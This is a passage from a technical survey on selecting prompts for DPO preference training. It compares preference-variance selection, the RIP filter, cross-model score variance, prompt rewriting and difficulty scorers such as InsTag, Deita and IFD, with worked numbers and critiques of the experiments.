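| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 6 | 5 | 0.191 |

Four responses form six pairs. On the second prompt, four pairs have a reward difference of 2, so the better response should win 88.1% of the time. The squared distance of the win probability from one half is 0.145 for these pairs and 0 for the two ties, which gives an average of 0.097. On the third prompt, three pairs have a difference of 6 and a nearly certain winner, and the other three are ties, which gives an average of 0.124. The third prompt, with one failed response, therefore ranks above the second, which has an even split between good and mediocre responses.

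That failure might reflect a habit that training should remove, or the reward model might have scored the response wrongly. The next section covers evidence that a wide spread in rewards can also mean the prompt itself is bad.

PVar limits the influence of one extreme score. If the failed response scored −40 instead of −4, the reward gap would rise to 42, but PVar would reach only 0.125. It also favours prompts whose responses earn several different levels of reward, like the fourth prompt, over those with a single outlier.

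However, the order of the two prompts depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If every score were three times as large, the even split would have a PVar of 0.165 and the prompt with one failure 0.125, reversing their order. Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models before comparing variances for a similar reason.

Guo and colleagues sample only five responses per prompt, which also makes the PVar estimate rough. Suppose the policy fails on a prompt one time in ten, and a failure earns a reward of −4 instead of 2. In 59% of samples of five, no response fails and the estimated PVar is zero. In another 33%, exactly one fails and the estimate is 0.099, although the true value is 0.045. The same prompt could therefore rank near the bottom or much higher by chance.

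Errors in the reward model add spread to the rewards that doesn't reflect differences in quality. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave different scores to the same response. If the scores of equally good responses contained independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected PVar would be about 0.025 instead of zero.

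### What the theorem proves

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its PVar:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 8\beta L\gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}$$

The proof divides the pairs of responses into near-ties, whose predicted probability is within $c$ of one half, and the rest. Near-ties contribute an amount proportional to $c$. The other pairs could each contribute more, but they make up at most $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of all pairs, by Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a variable is far from its mean. Choosing $c$ to minimise the sum of the two contributions gives the cube root.

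A low PVar therefore means a small update, under the theorem's assumptions. A high PVar only raises the upper bound on the update's size, so the update may still be small, or it may be large and harmful. The bound also changes slowly with PVar, differing by only 8% between the even split and the prompt with one failure in the table.

The assumptions are a more serious problem. The proof treats the chosen and rejected responses as two independent draws from the policy, without a label to determine which is which. It also computes PVar from the policy's implicit reward, which is zero for every response when DPO training begins. Every prompt then has a PVar of zero, so the theorem implies that no prompt produces a gradient. This is correct when winners are assigned at random, because the updates cancel out on average, but with real labels DPO starts learning at once.

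The argument can be partly repaired by assuming that labellers choose at random between equally good responses. Their labels on near-ties then also cancel out on average, and the first updates shrink with the labellers' preference variance. But in their main experiments, Guo and colleagues always take the best-scoring response as chosen and the worst as rejected. A pair with scores of 1.01 and 1.00 therefore has the same initial weight in the DPO loss as a pair with scores of 2 and −4. The first pair's update will be small if the two texts are nearly the same, but similar rewards alone don't make it small.

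In practice, the developer estimates PVar before training, using an external reward model. A second theorem covers this case by adding an error term to PVar inside the cube root. One part of this term is twice the largest disagreement between the policy's implicit reward and the external reward, over all possible responses. PVar can't exceed 0.25, so a disagreement of 0.125 on a single response makes the error as large as the highest possible PVar. If two responses have external rewards that differ by 2, this part alone is at least 2 at the start of training. The bound is then too loose to justify ranking one prompt above another. Guo and colleagues argue that their results suggest the errors are under control, so the case for PVar depends on the experiments.

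Choosing high-PVar prompts is also in tension with the theory of labels as measurements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison with winning probability $p$ gives information about the reward in proportion to $p(1-p)$, for a given difference in features. The average of $p(1-p)$ over a prompt's pairs is exactly $0.25 - \mathrm{PVar}$, so high-PVar prompts are those where the reward model can best predict the labels. A high PVar means that the reward model predicts people will agree on most pairs, although Guo and colleagues write that such prompts often reflect human disagreement. On the prompt with one failure, the model predicts the winner of the best-against-worst pair with 99.8% confidence, so paying a person to label that pair is worthwhile mainly if the model might be wrong.

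### Experiments with preference variance

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO separately on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena conversations, and scored the responses with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Each cell lists the win rates for the top, random and bottom halves, in that order.

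| Policy and prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 34.9 / 34.8 | 32.2 / 31.0 / 30.7 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 33.6 / 32.9 | 30.0 / 28.8 / 29.2 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 31.0 / 30.1 | 19.6 / 17.7 / 18.8 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 29.1 / 28.2 | 20.4 / 18.0 / 16.7 |

The top half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of these scores at 1 to 2 points, so most of the differences are weak evidence on their own. Their consistency is more persuasive, since the top half again beat the random half on both benchmarks in all four settings in a repeat of the experiment with $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1.

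The Arena-Hard scores for Mistral on Chatbot Arena prompts are identical in the two experiments, which suggests that one set of results appears twice. Counting it once leaves seven Arena-Hard comparisons, and the top half scored higher in all of them. If the rule had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the top half would score higher in all seven less than 1% of the time, but the comparisons are not fully independent because they reuse the same prompts and policies.

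The bottom half scored higher than the random half on Arena-Hard in two of the four settings in the table. If a prompt's value rose steadily with its PVar, the random half should score about midway between the top and bottom halves, because it draws equally from both.

Training loss also fell faster and ended lower on the top half, but this may be because its pairs were easier for the policy to separate. Each pair consists of the best and worst responses to a prompt, so high-PVar prompts tend to supply pairs with large reward gaps. The benchmark gains could also come from these clearer pairs rather than from better prompts.

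Guo and colleagues also compared PVar with a simpler rule, which selects the half of the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses. They used two other datasets, WebGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Skywork reward models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. With Llama as the policy, PVar scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points in raw win rate and 0.4 to 2.1 points in length-controlled win rate.

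They report that PVar's advantage widens significantly with the smallest reward model, but their results don't clearly support this. On HH-RLHF, the advantage in plain win rate was 2.0 points with the 8-billion and 3-billion models and 1.0 with the 1-billion model. The length-controlled advantage was largest with the 3-billion model on both datasets. The results suggest that a smaller reward model can select prompts about as well as a larger one, which would reduce the compute needed to apply the rule.

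In this comparison, models trained on the half of HH-RLHF prompts with the lowest PVar had a higher length-controlled win rate than models trained on the half with the largest reward gaps, by 0.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.2 points with the 3-billion-parameter one. These differences are small and may be noise. But if a wide spread made prompts valuable however it was measured, the low-PVar half should have done worse.

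### A tenth of UltraFeedback

In the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, Guo and colleagues report that Llama did better after training on the top tenth of the prompts by PVar than after training on all of them. Training on the smaller set gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 32.5% for the full set, and 30.3% against 28.8% on Arena-Hard. The plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.0%, against 36.5% at the best checkpoint of the full run. They call this last difference significant, but half a point is well within their own standard error.

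Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) confirm in *UltraFeedback* that GPT-4, not people, made these labels. GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 63,967 instructions, with the responses drawn from a pool of 17 models.

Guo and colleagues estimate PVar from responses they generate themselves, but in this experiment they trained on pairs of responses from other models. A prompt on which Llama's answers vary widely may therefore come with two UltraFeedback responses of similar quality. This makes the result less open to the objection that PVar merely selects pairs with large reward gaps. However, the theorem assumes that the responses come from the policy, so it does not apply to this result.

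The experiment also lacks a model trained on a random tenth of the prompts. Without one, the result could mean that PVar finds the most useful prompts, or that 6,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback pairs are enough for this policy. If the second explanation is right, a developer could skip nine-tenths of the labels without sampling and scoring about 300,000 responses to choose the prompts.

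## When does a wide spread of rewards mean that the prompt itself is bad?

Widely different rewards can be a sign that a prompt is unclear, as well as a sign that the policy can learn from it, which is how they are interpreted when prompts are chosen by preference variance. Suppose a user pastes forty lines of code into a chatbot and asks nothing. One response explains the code, another rewrites it, a third looks for bugs, and a reward model gives them very different scores. The scores differ because nobody knows what the user wanted. If a label ranks the explanation above the rewrite, the policy may learn little from it that helps on other prompts.

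Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *R.I.P* that unclear, ambiguous or contradictory prompts tend to get worse responses, and that the quality of those responses varies more because the prompt doesn't make clear what the user meant. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore removes prompts with large reward gaps. A rule based on high PVar would probably keep many of these prompts.

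### How RIP filters prompts

The policy answers each prompt 64 times, a reward model scores the responses, and the best and worst form the pair. RIP then keeps a prompt only if it passes three tests:

- The rejected response has a high reward.
- The rejected response is long.
- The reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small.

Yu and colleagues included length because earlier studies had linked response length, including that of rejected responses, to the trained model's performance. They tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure, and their best model used the median for all three. With ArmoRM, whose scores differ by only hundredths of a point, the medians were a reward of 0.126, a length of 1,878 (apparently in characters) and a gap of 0.042.

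The wool-rug prompt passes all three tests if its best answer scores 0.16 and its worst scores 0.14 and is 2,000 characters long. If a user types only "wine rug wool" and the scores range from 0.15 down to 0.08, the prompt fails the reward and gap tests, even though its best answer scores nearly as high.

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They removed non-English prompts and about 70,000 near-identical requests for image descriptions, which left 190,000 opening prompts. They trained on 20,000 of these because larger samples brought little improvement. RIP kept 4,538 of the 20,000.

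The table gives the scores after DPO on all the prompts and on those that RIP kept. WildBench, the third benchmark, uses checklists to grade responses to 1,024 difficult user queries.

| Prompts and policy | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4 → 57.8 | 37.9 → 43.1 | 41.5 → 45.6 |
| WildChat, Llama 3.3 70B | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
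| WildChat, Llama 3.1 8B, scores from a language-model judge | 5,999 of 16,837 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B, human ratings | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |

Most of these gains are much larger than those from choosing high-PVar prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt and reused the thresholds from the smaller model, so RIP kept 44% of the prompts instead of 23%. WildBench takes its queries from WildChat, so its scores partly reflect how well the policy does on prompts similar to its training prompts.

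Filtering also helped when the training set stayed the same size. Yu and colleagues filtered a larger pool down to 20,000 prompts, and the length-controlled win rate rose to 58.5%, ten points above the result for 20,000 unfiltered prompts, so the smaller training set does not explain the improvement. Longer answers do not explain it either. Although RIP favours long responses, the policy's AlpacaEval answers averaged 2,048 characters with RIP and 2,134 without it.

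### Does a large reward gap reveal a bad prompt?

The quality of the rejected response accounts for most of RIP's success. Without the gap test, RIP kept 6,762 WildChat prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 57.1% on AlpacaEval 2, 42.3 on Arena-Hard and 45.5 on WildBench. Adding the gap test raised these scores by only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 points. The plain AlpacaEval win rate rose more, from 52.9% to 57.2%. On HelpSteer2, the best filter used only the length of the rejected response, so that result provides no evidence about reward spread.

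Yu and colleagues also tested the measures one at a time, using ArmoRM to score each trained policy on 470 validation prompts:

| WildChat prompts used for training | Average validation reward |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1831 |
| Half with the smallest reward gaps | 0.1854 |
| Half with the largest reward gaps | 0.1799 |
| 40% with the highest rejected reward | 0.1880 |
| All three tests | 0.1898 |

The two gap results conflict most directly with the PVar experiments. Both teams trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on best-against-worst pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, but reached opposite conclusions about wide spread. The WildChat test used ArmoRM to choose the prompts, determine the labels and grade the policies, so ArmoRM's errors could affect every step. But small gaps also did better on HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses. The half with the smallest gaps reached 0.1480, the full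 set 0.1458 and the half with the largest gaps 0.1448. These differences are small and reported without standard errors.

Even if large reward gaps make prompts less useful, the prompts may not be badly written. GPT-4 Turbo rated the usefulness of all 20,000 WildChat prompts without seeing any responses, and rated 31.6% low quality. Filtering by the reward of the rejected response cut this share to 7.9%, and filtering by its length cut it to 14.5%, but filtering by reward gap cut it only to 26.5%. If the gap filter removed half the prompts, only about 37% of those it removed had been rated low quality. Yu and colleagues write that prompts with larger gaps are not necessarily low quality. Many of their examples are short technical requests such as "improve this code", which a model can reasonably answer in several ways.

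Removing bad prompts directly also failed to reproduce RIP's results. Llama 3.1 405B judged whether each prompt was useful, which left 4,299 prompts, almost as many as RIP kept. Training on them gave 42.0 on Arena-Hard, close to RIP's 43.1, but 45.5% on AlpacaEval 2, lower than with no filtering. Either the judge missed many of the harmful prompts, or RIP's gain on AlpacaEval comes from something other than clearer prompts.

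The problem may instead lie in the pairs. The worst of 64 responses may be so poor that the policy learns little from rejecting it. To test this, Yu and colleagues kept all the prompts but replaced the worst response with one at the 25th percentile of reward. Arena-Hard rose from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. Both gains were more than half the size of RIP's, but AlpacaEval 2 did not improve. Yu and colleagues conclude that a low rejected reward or a large gap indicates a bad prompt more than a bad pair. Their AlpacaEval 2 result supports this, but the gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that the pairs matter as well.

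### Variance across several models

He and colleagues also found that prompts with little spread worked better, but they measured it across different models. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and sampled five responses to each from a pool of 17 open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every response from 0 to 9. They then computed the variance of the five scores and divided the prompts into three bands:

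- low, with a variance of at most 1.5
- middle, above 1.5 and up to 3
- high, above 3

He and colleagues grouped prompts into bands by the variance of their scores. Scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7 put a prompt in the low band, while 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4 put it in the high band. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, on pairs from each band. The low band gave the best results on all their benchmarks, beating higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. When a Qwen model supplied the scores instead, the low band again did best on every benchmark except Eurus, a set of coding, mathematics and reasoning tests.

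He and colleagues interpret low variance as a sign that the responses differ in subtle ways that the policy can learn from. They suggest that high-variance prompts produce obvious errors or lack detail. But low-variance prompts also did better, by an average of 2.2 points, than prompts that two language models had given top marks for clarity, specificity and coherence, so clear wording does not seem to be the whole explanation, as with RIP.

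Better pairs don't fully explain the advantage either. When He and colleagues added low-variance selection to a set-up that already used pairs with moderate gaps and high scores, the average over five benchmarks still rose by 1.07 points.

However, variance across models depends on which models answer. Average scores in the pool ranged from 3.6 for Phi-3-mini to 7.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. If four capable models score 7 and a weak one scores 3, the prompt falls outside the low-variance band, even if it is clear and the policy would answer it equally well every time.

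The low band may also contain better responses. Scores cannot exceed 9, so a prompt on which every model does very well must have low variance. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the distribution of score gaps the same and compared pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better on average. Since the bands are defined by variance alone, without controlling for average score, some of the low band's advantage could come from the quality of its responses.

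### Repairing weak prompts instead of dropping them

Filtering discards a user's request because of how the user worded it. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, rewrite such prompts instead. They first used 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts to check how a prompt's quality affects its responses. A language model rated the prompts, Llama 3 8B answered them, and a reward model scored the answers. The table shows averages for 16 responses per prompt; the last column is the difference between the other two.

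| Prompt quality | Best reward | Worst reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Low | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.065 |

Low-quality prompts have a wider spread of rewards, as Yu and colleagues predicted, but their gap is only about an eighth larger, while their worst reward is almost a third lower. This fits the finding that the reward of the rejected response identifies bad prompts much better than the gap does.

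Their method repairs a prompt in a loop:

1. The policy writes two responses, and ArmoRM scores them.
2. If both scores are at least 0.13, the prompt stays as it is.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o rates the prompt from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format, with a short note on each.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using these notes, and the policy answers the new version.
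5. The loop repeats up to three times, and the final two responses form the pair.

One UltraFeedback prompt is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" The prompt didn't contain the information needed to answer, and the policy made up lengths of 2 and 2.5 centimetres. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt as a request for the typical length of needles that vets use on monkeys' ears. The new answers were more plausible, but the rewritten prompt is arguably a different question. People compared 60 prompts with their rewritten versions and judged that two-thirds kept the same intent, 22% had changed slightly and 8% had become a different task.

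Lee and colleagues applied the loop to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After DPO, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 18.8% with the rewritten prompts and 11.9% with the originals. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 14.6% and 13.0%. With SimPO, a related training method, the gains were 4.4 points for Llama and 0.6 for Mistral. Feedback and rewriting cost about $0.0026 per prompt, or $83 for one round over the whole set.

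The benefit may come more from rewriting itself than from finding and repairing weak prompts. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, regardless of its rewards, and Llama's win rate reached 19.5%. Without the seven criteria, it still reached 16.2%. It is also unclear how selective the threshold was. Lee and colleagues say that 0.13 marks the top 30% of rewards and also that it leads to rewriting about 30% of prompts. But if only 30% of responses score above 0.13, at least 70% of prompts must have a response below it.

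The gain was smaller when a different reward model assigned the final labels, with win rates of 13.9% for rewritten prompts and 11.7% for the originals. Rewriting also added only 0.3 to 0.7 points in three tests where the policy generated new training pairs over several rounds.

### Why did RIP fail on UltraFeedback?

Lee and colleagues included RIP as a baseline, and it did worse than no filtering. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.2% before preference training, 11.9% after training on all the original prompts, and 8.6% after training with RIP. On MT-Bench, its win rate against GPT-3.5 was 39.7% with all the prompts and 29.7% with RIP. A simpler filter based on reward alone also lowered the results, to 9.0% on AlpacaEval 2, so the problem may be dropping prompts in this set-up rather than RIP's particular tests.

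The starting model could be the reason. Yu and colleagues began with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, while Lee and colleagues began with a supervised fine-tuned model, which may need more pairs. If RIP had kept the same share of prompts as on WildChat, only about 7,300 of the 32,000 would have remained. UltraFeedback may also contain fewer broken prompts than raw chat logs, in which case filtering would help less, but losing good prompts would do just as much harm. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

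The comparison is also uncertain. The description of the RIP baseline lists the three measures but omits the thresholds and the number of prompts kept. In another experiment that Lee and colleagues describe as having the same settings, the model trained on original prompts reached 17.6% instead of 11.9%. This 5.7-point difference is larger than the 3.3 points by which RIP fell short. RIP's shortfall is a reason to doubt that it works everywhere, but it does little to undermine the large gains on WildChat.

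### Can both readings of spread be right?

Guo and colleagues did better with high-spread prompts, and Yu and colleagues and He and colleagues with low-spread ones. Their studies differ in almost every other respect:

| Study | Measure | Responses per prompt | Prompts | Starting policy | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PVar | 5 from the policy | UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena, WebGPT, HH-RLHF | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct | 50% or 10% of prompts |
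| Yu and colleagues | Reward gap, plus reward and length of the rejected response | 32 or 64 from the policy | WildChat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 23% or 44% of prompts |
| He and colleagues | Variance of scores from 0 to 9 | 5 from several models | ShareGPT | Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 30,000 pairs |
| Lee and colleagues | Lower of two rewards | 2 from the policy | UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | All prompts, some rewritten |

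The HelpSteer2 experiment is not in the table because its two responses per prompt came from other models and its filter did not use spread.

The best-supported explanation is that the level of reward matters more than the spread. PVar does not depend on the level. Rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3 have the same PVar as rewards of 13, 11, 9 and 7, although every response to the second prompt may be good. RIP includes a test of the level, and it keeps most of its benefit when the gap test is removed. A poor worst response also widens the gap, so a test for small gaps partly repeats the test for a high rejected reward. Two-thirds of the prompts that passed RIP's reward and length tests also passed the gap test, compared with half of all prompts. If the level matters more, RIP's gains are compatible with a benefit from high PVar among prompts with the same level of reward. Guo and colleagues did not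 control for level, so this remains untested.

Using the reward level also has a drawback, because RIP applies one threshold to every prompt even though absolute rewards may not be comparable between prompts.

The measures also respond differently to rare failures, which a sample of five responses often misses. If the policy fails on a prompt 5% of the time, a sample of 64 will contain at least one failure in 96% of cases, but a sample of five will in only 23%. Both rules would then tend to drop the prompt, RIP because the reward gap is too large and the PVar rule because the reward variance is too small. Guo and colleagues' results partly fit this account, since prompts with high PVar did better than prompts with large gaps.

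The disagreement could also depend partly on which reward model a developer uses, because reward models have different scales. On ArmoRM's scale, a gap of 0.042 corresponds to a predicted win probability of only 51%. For differences this small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, so PVar is roughly one-eighth of the reward variance. It would then rank prompts almost exactly as reward variance does and lose its resistance to extreme scores.

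A more appealing explanation is that spread has two causes. When a policy answers a clear prompt well only half the time, labels can teach it to do so more reliably. Spread can also come from a vague prompt, because the responses reflect different guesses about what the user wanted. Guo and colleagues illustrate high PVar with "How to hack a computer?", which a policy might answer with anything from a refusal to full instructions. The prompt is clear, and labels could teach the policy to refuse consistently, but RIP would probably drop it because refusals tend to be short and get low rewards. This explanation is still conjecture, since none of these studies compares clear and vague prompts with equally wide spreads. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings also suggest that most large gaps on WildChat do not come from bad prompts.

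The source of the prompts cannot explain the conflict alone. The Chatbot Arena prompts came from ordinary users, as WildChat's did, yet the high-PVar half of them did better than a random half. Wide spread might still be a worse sign in raw logs such as WildChat than in a curated dataset, because raw logs contain many broken prompts.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could use one policy to sample 64 responses to each prompt in a mixed pool from WildChat and UltraFeedback. Without seeing the responses, people would judge whether each prompt was clear. The researcher could then build eight training sets of equal size, one for each combination of clear or unclear wording, high or low PVar, and high or low average reward, plus a random set as a control.

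Each set would need two versions. One would pair each prompt's best response with its worst, as Guo et al. and Yu et al. do. The other would use pairs that all have the same reward gap, which is possible because a prompt with widely spread rewards usually also has some responses with similar scores. With three training runs per version, the experiment would take 54 runs.

The explanations predict different results:

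- If unclear wording is the problem, high PVar should help on clear prompts and hurt on unclear ones.
- If the level of reward is what matters, sets with the same average reward should do about equally well whatever their PVar.
- If the pairs are the problem, the difference between high and low PVar should disappear when all pairs have the same gap.

The researcher could also rewrite the unclear prompts and train on them again, to compare repairing prompts with dropping them when the training sets are the same size. People, or at least a second reward model, should supply the labels. Otherwise, the same error that makes a prompt's rewards look widely spread could also determine which response is labeled as better.

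## How can a model score the difficulty of a prompt?

A low reward can mean that a prompt is unclear or that it is hard for the policy. A developer who wants to favour or avoid hard prompts needs a way to estimate difficulty. The available scorers use the prompt alone, the prompt with a response, or the policy's own attempts at an answer. Researchers designed several of these scorers in 2023 to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, where every prompt comes with one answer to imitate, and later tried them on preference data.

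### Scores from the prompt alone

One approach is to count the things a prompt asks for. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT tag each intention in a prompt, which produced more than 100,000 different tags. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged similar ones, which left 6,587. A prompt's complexity is its number of tags. "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy" has three: food recommendation, quantity and health. The count doesn't measure how hard each requirement is, so "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem" might have only one or two tags.

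ChatGPT is too expensive to run on every prompt in a large pool, so Lu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce the tags. On 1,000 held-out examples, its tags matched ChatGPT's with an F1 score (a measure of overlap) of 31.8% when the wording had to be identical, and 73.4% when close synonyms also counted as matches.

A developer can also ask a model to rate difficulty directly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, asked ChatGPT to rate the difficulty and complexity of prompts from 1 to 10. "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" received an 8. Three versions that were more elaborate received 8, 7 and 8, so the ratings barely distinguished the four prompts.

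To get finer distinctions, Liu and colleagues trained their own complexity scorer, which is part of a selection method called Deita:

1. They took 2,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset.
2. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt five times, making it more complex each time by adding a constraint, for example, or asking for more steps of reasoning.
3. ChatGPT scored all six versions side by side, from 1 to 5, with a 6 for any prompt too complex for it to answer.
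4. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to predict these scores from the prompt, and then scored the whole pool.

In side-by-side scoring, the four versions of the birthday prompt received scores of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The version that scored 6 asks for an "introspective" greeting to someone fond of "a particular species of fauna", and suggests including personal memories. It has more requirements than the original, but ChatGPT could certainly have answered it, so the score is a poor measure of difficulty.

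The Arena-Hard checklist also gives a score, the number of its seven qualities that GPT-4-Turbo finds in a prompt. The wool-rug prompt is specific and requires some knowledge of stains, so it might score two, even if the policy always answers it perfectly.

### Scores from a prompt and its response

If a language model finds a good response hard to predict, the prompt may be hard for that model. The usual measure is the average loss per token:

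$$L(y\mid x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th of the response's $N$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it. Perplexity is $e^{L(y\mid x)}$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step.

A response can also have high perplexity because its content is unusual, whatever the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, try to correct for this with Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which compares the loss with and without the prompt:

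$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y)}$$

A low IFD means that the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. Li and colleagues treat a high IFD as a sign of a difficult prompt. An IFD above 1 means that the prompt makes the response harder to predict, so they assume that the two don't match and drop the example. Before scoring, they fine-tune the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions.

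Suppose the cold-water answer to the wool-rug prompt has a loss of 1.2 with the prompt and 2.0 without it. Now suppose the same answer is attached to a much vaguer prompt:

| Prompt | Loss with prompt | Loss without prompt | Perplexity | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| "Tell me something useful." | 1.9 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0.95 |

Both measures make the second prompt look harder, although almost any sensible answer would be acceptable. The prompt contains so little information that no model could predict this particular response from it.

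Yu and colleagues, who tested these measures against RIP, computed both on the chosen response. A developer knows which response is chosen only after labelling, so filtering preference data this way saves no labels. The policy had also generated the response itself, so a high perplexity meant that the policy had been unlikely to give that answer, not that it had found someone else's answer hard to predict.

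### Scores from the policy's own attempts

The most direct way to measure difficulty is to have the policy answer the prompt several times. If a program can check the answers, the score is the pass rate. A policy that solves a mathematics problem in three of eight attempts has a pass rate of 37.5%. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true pass rate is 10%, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and the problem will look impossible.

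No program can check advice about a wool rug, so a developer has to score the answers with a reward model. If four answers earn rewards of 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean reward is 1.2, and a lower mean suggests a harder prompt. However, the reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which do not fix the level of reward across prompts. If it scores all poems lower than all recipes, prompts for poems will look harder even when the policy writes poems well. Pass rates do not have this problem, but they exist only for prompts with checkable answers.

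### How well do these scores work as filters?

Liu and colleagues compared several scorers in supervised fine-tuning. They used a pool of about 300,000 examples from the training data of strong open models, and a weaker pool of 100,000. For each scorer, they selected the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, and measured its MT-Bench score.

| Scorer | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
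|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Deita complexity scorer | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Number of InsTag tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Length of the prompt | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT rating, 50,000 examples only | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Deita complexity scorer, 50,000 examples only | 5.73 | 5.29 |

The Deita scorer did best, partly because it costs less to run and so could choose from more examples. Liu and colleagues ran the ChatGPT rating on only 50,000 examples from each pool because of its cost. When the Deita scorer was also limited to 50,000 examples, it still beat the rating but fell slightly below a random draw on the stronger pool. It needed a much larger pool to find 6,000 examples that were clearly better than average.

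Lu and colleagues also found that more tags per prompt went with higher MT-Bench scores. They built ten training sets averaging 6.7 to 16.6 tags per prompt, and all ten beat random sets averaging about 4.5. But the ten sets covered every tag in the pool, while the random sets covered only 71.9%, so the gain could come from variety as well as complexity.

The poor result for IFD on the weaker pool conflicts with Li and colleagues' experiments. They trained one model on the 5% of Alpaca that their method selected and another on the full dataset. People preferred the first model's answers on 49 of 100 prompts and the second's on 26, with 25 ties. Alpaca also makes up half of Liu and colleagues' weaker pool, but much of the rest comes from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, many of which have answers of only a few words. Liu and colleagues found that examples with high perplexity typically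 had very short responses, and the same problem may affect IFD.

Yu and colleagues tried similar scorers on preference data, using WildChat prompts, Llama 3.1 8B and DPO. They tested several cut-offs for most scorers and reported the best.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Judge, useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
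| Judge, rating from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Number of InsTag tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Perplexity of the chosen response | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| IFD with the chosen response | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |

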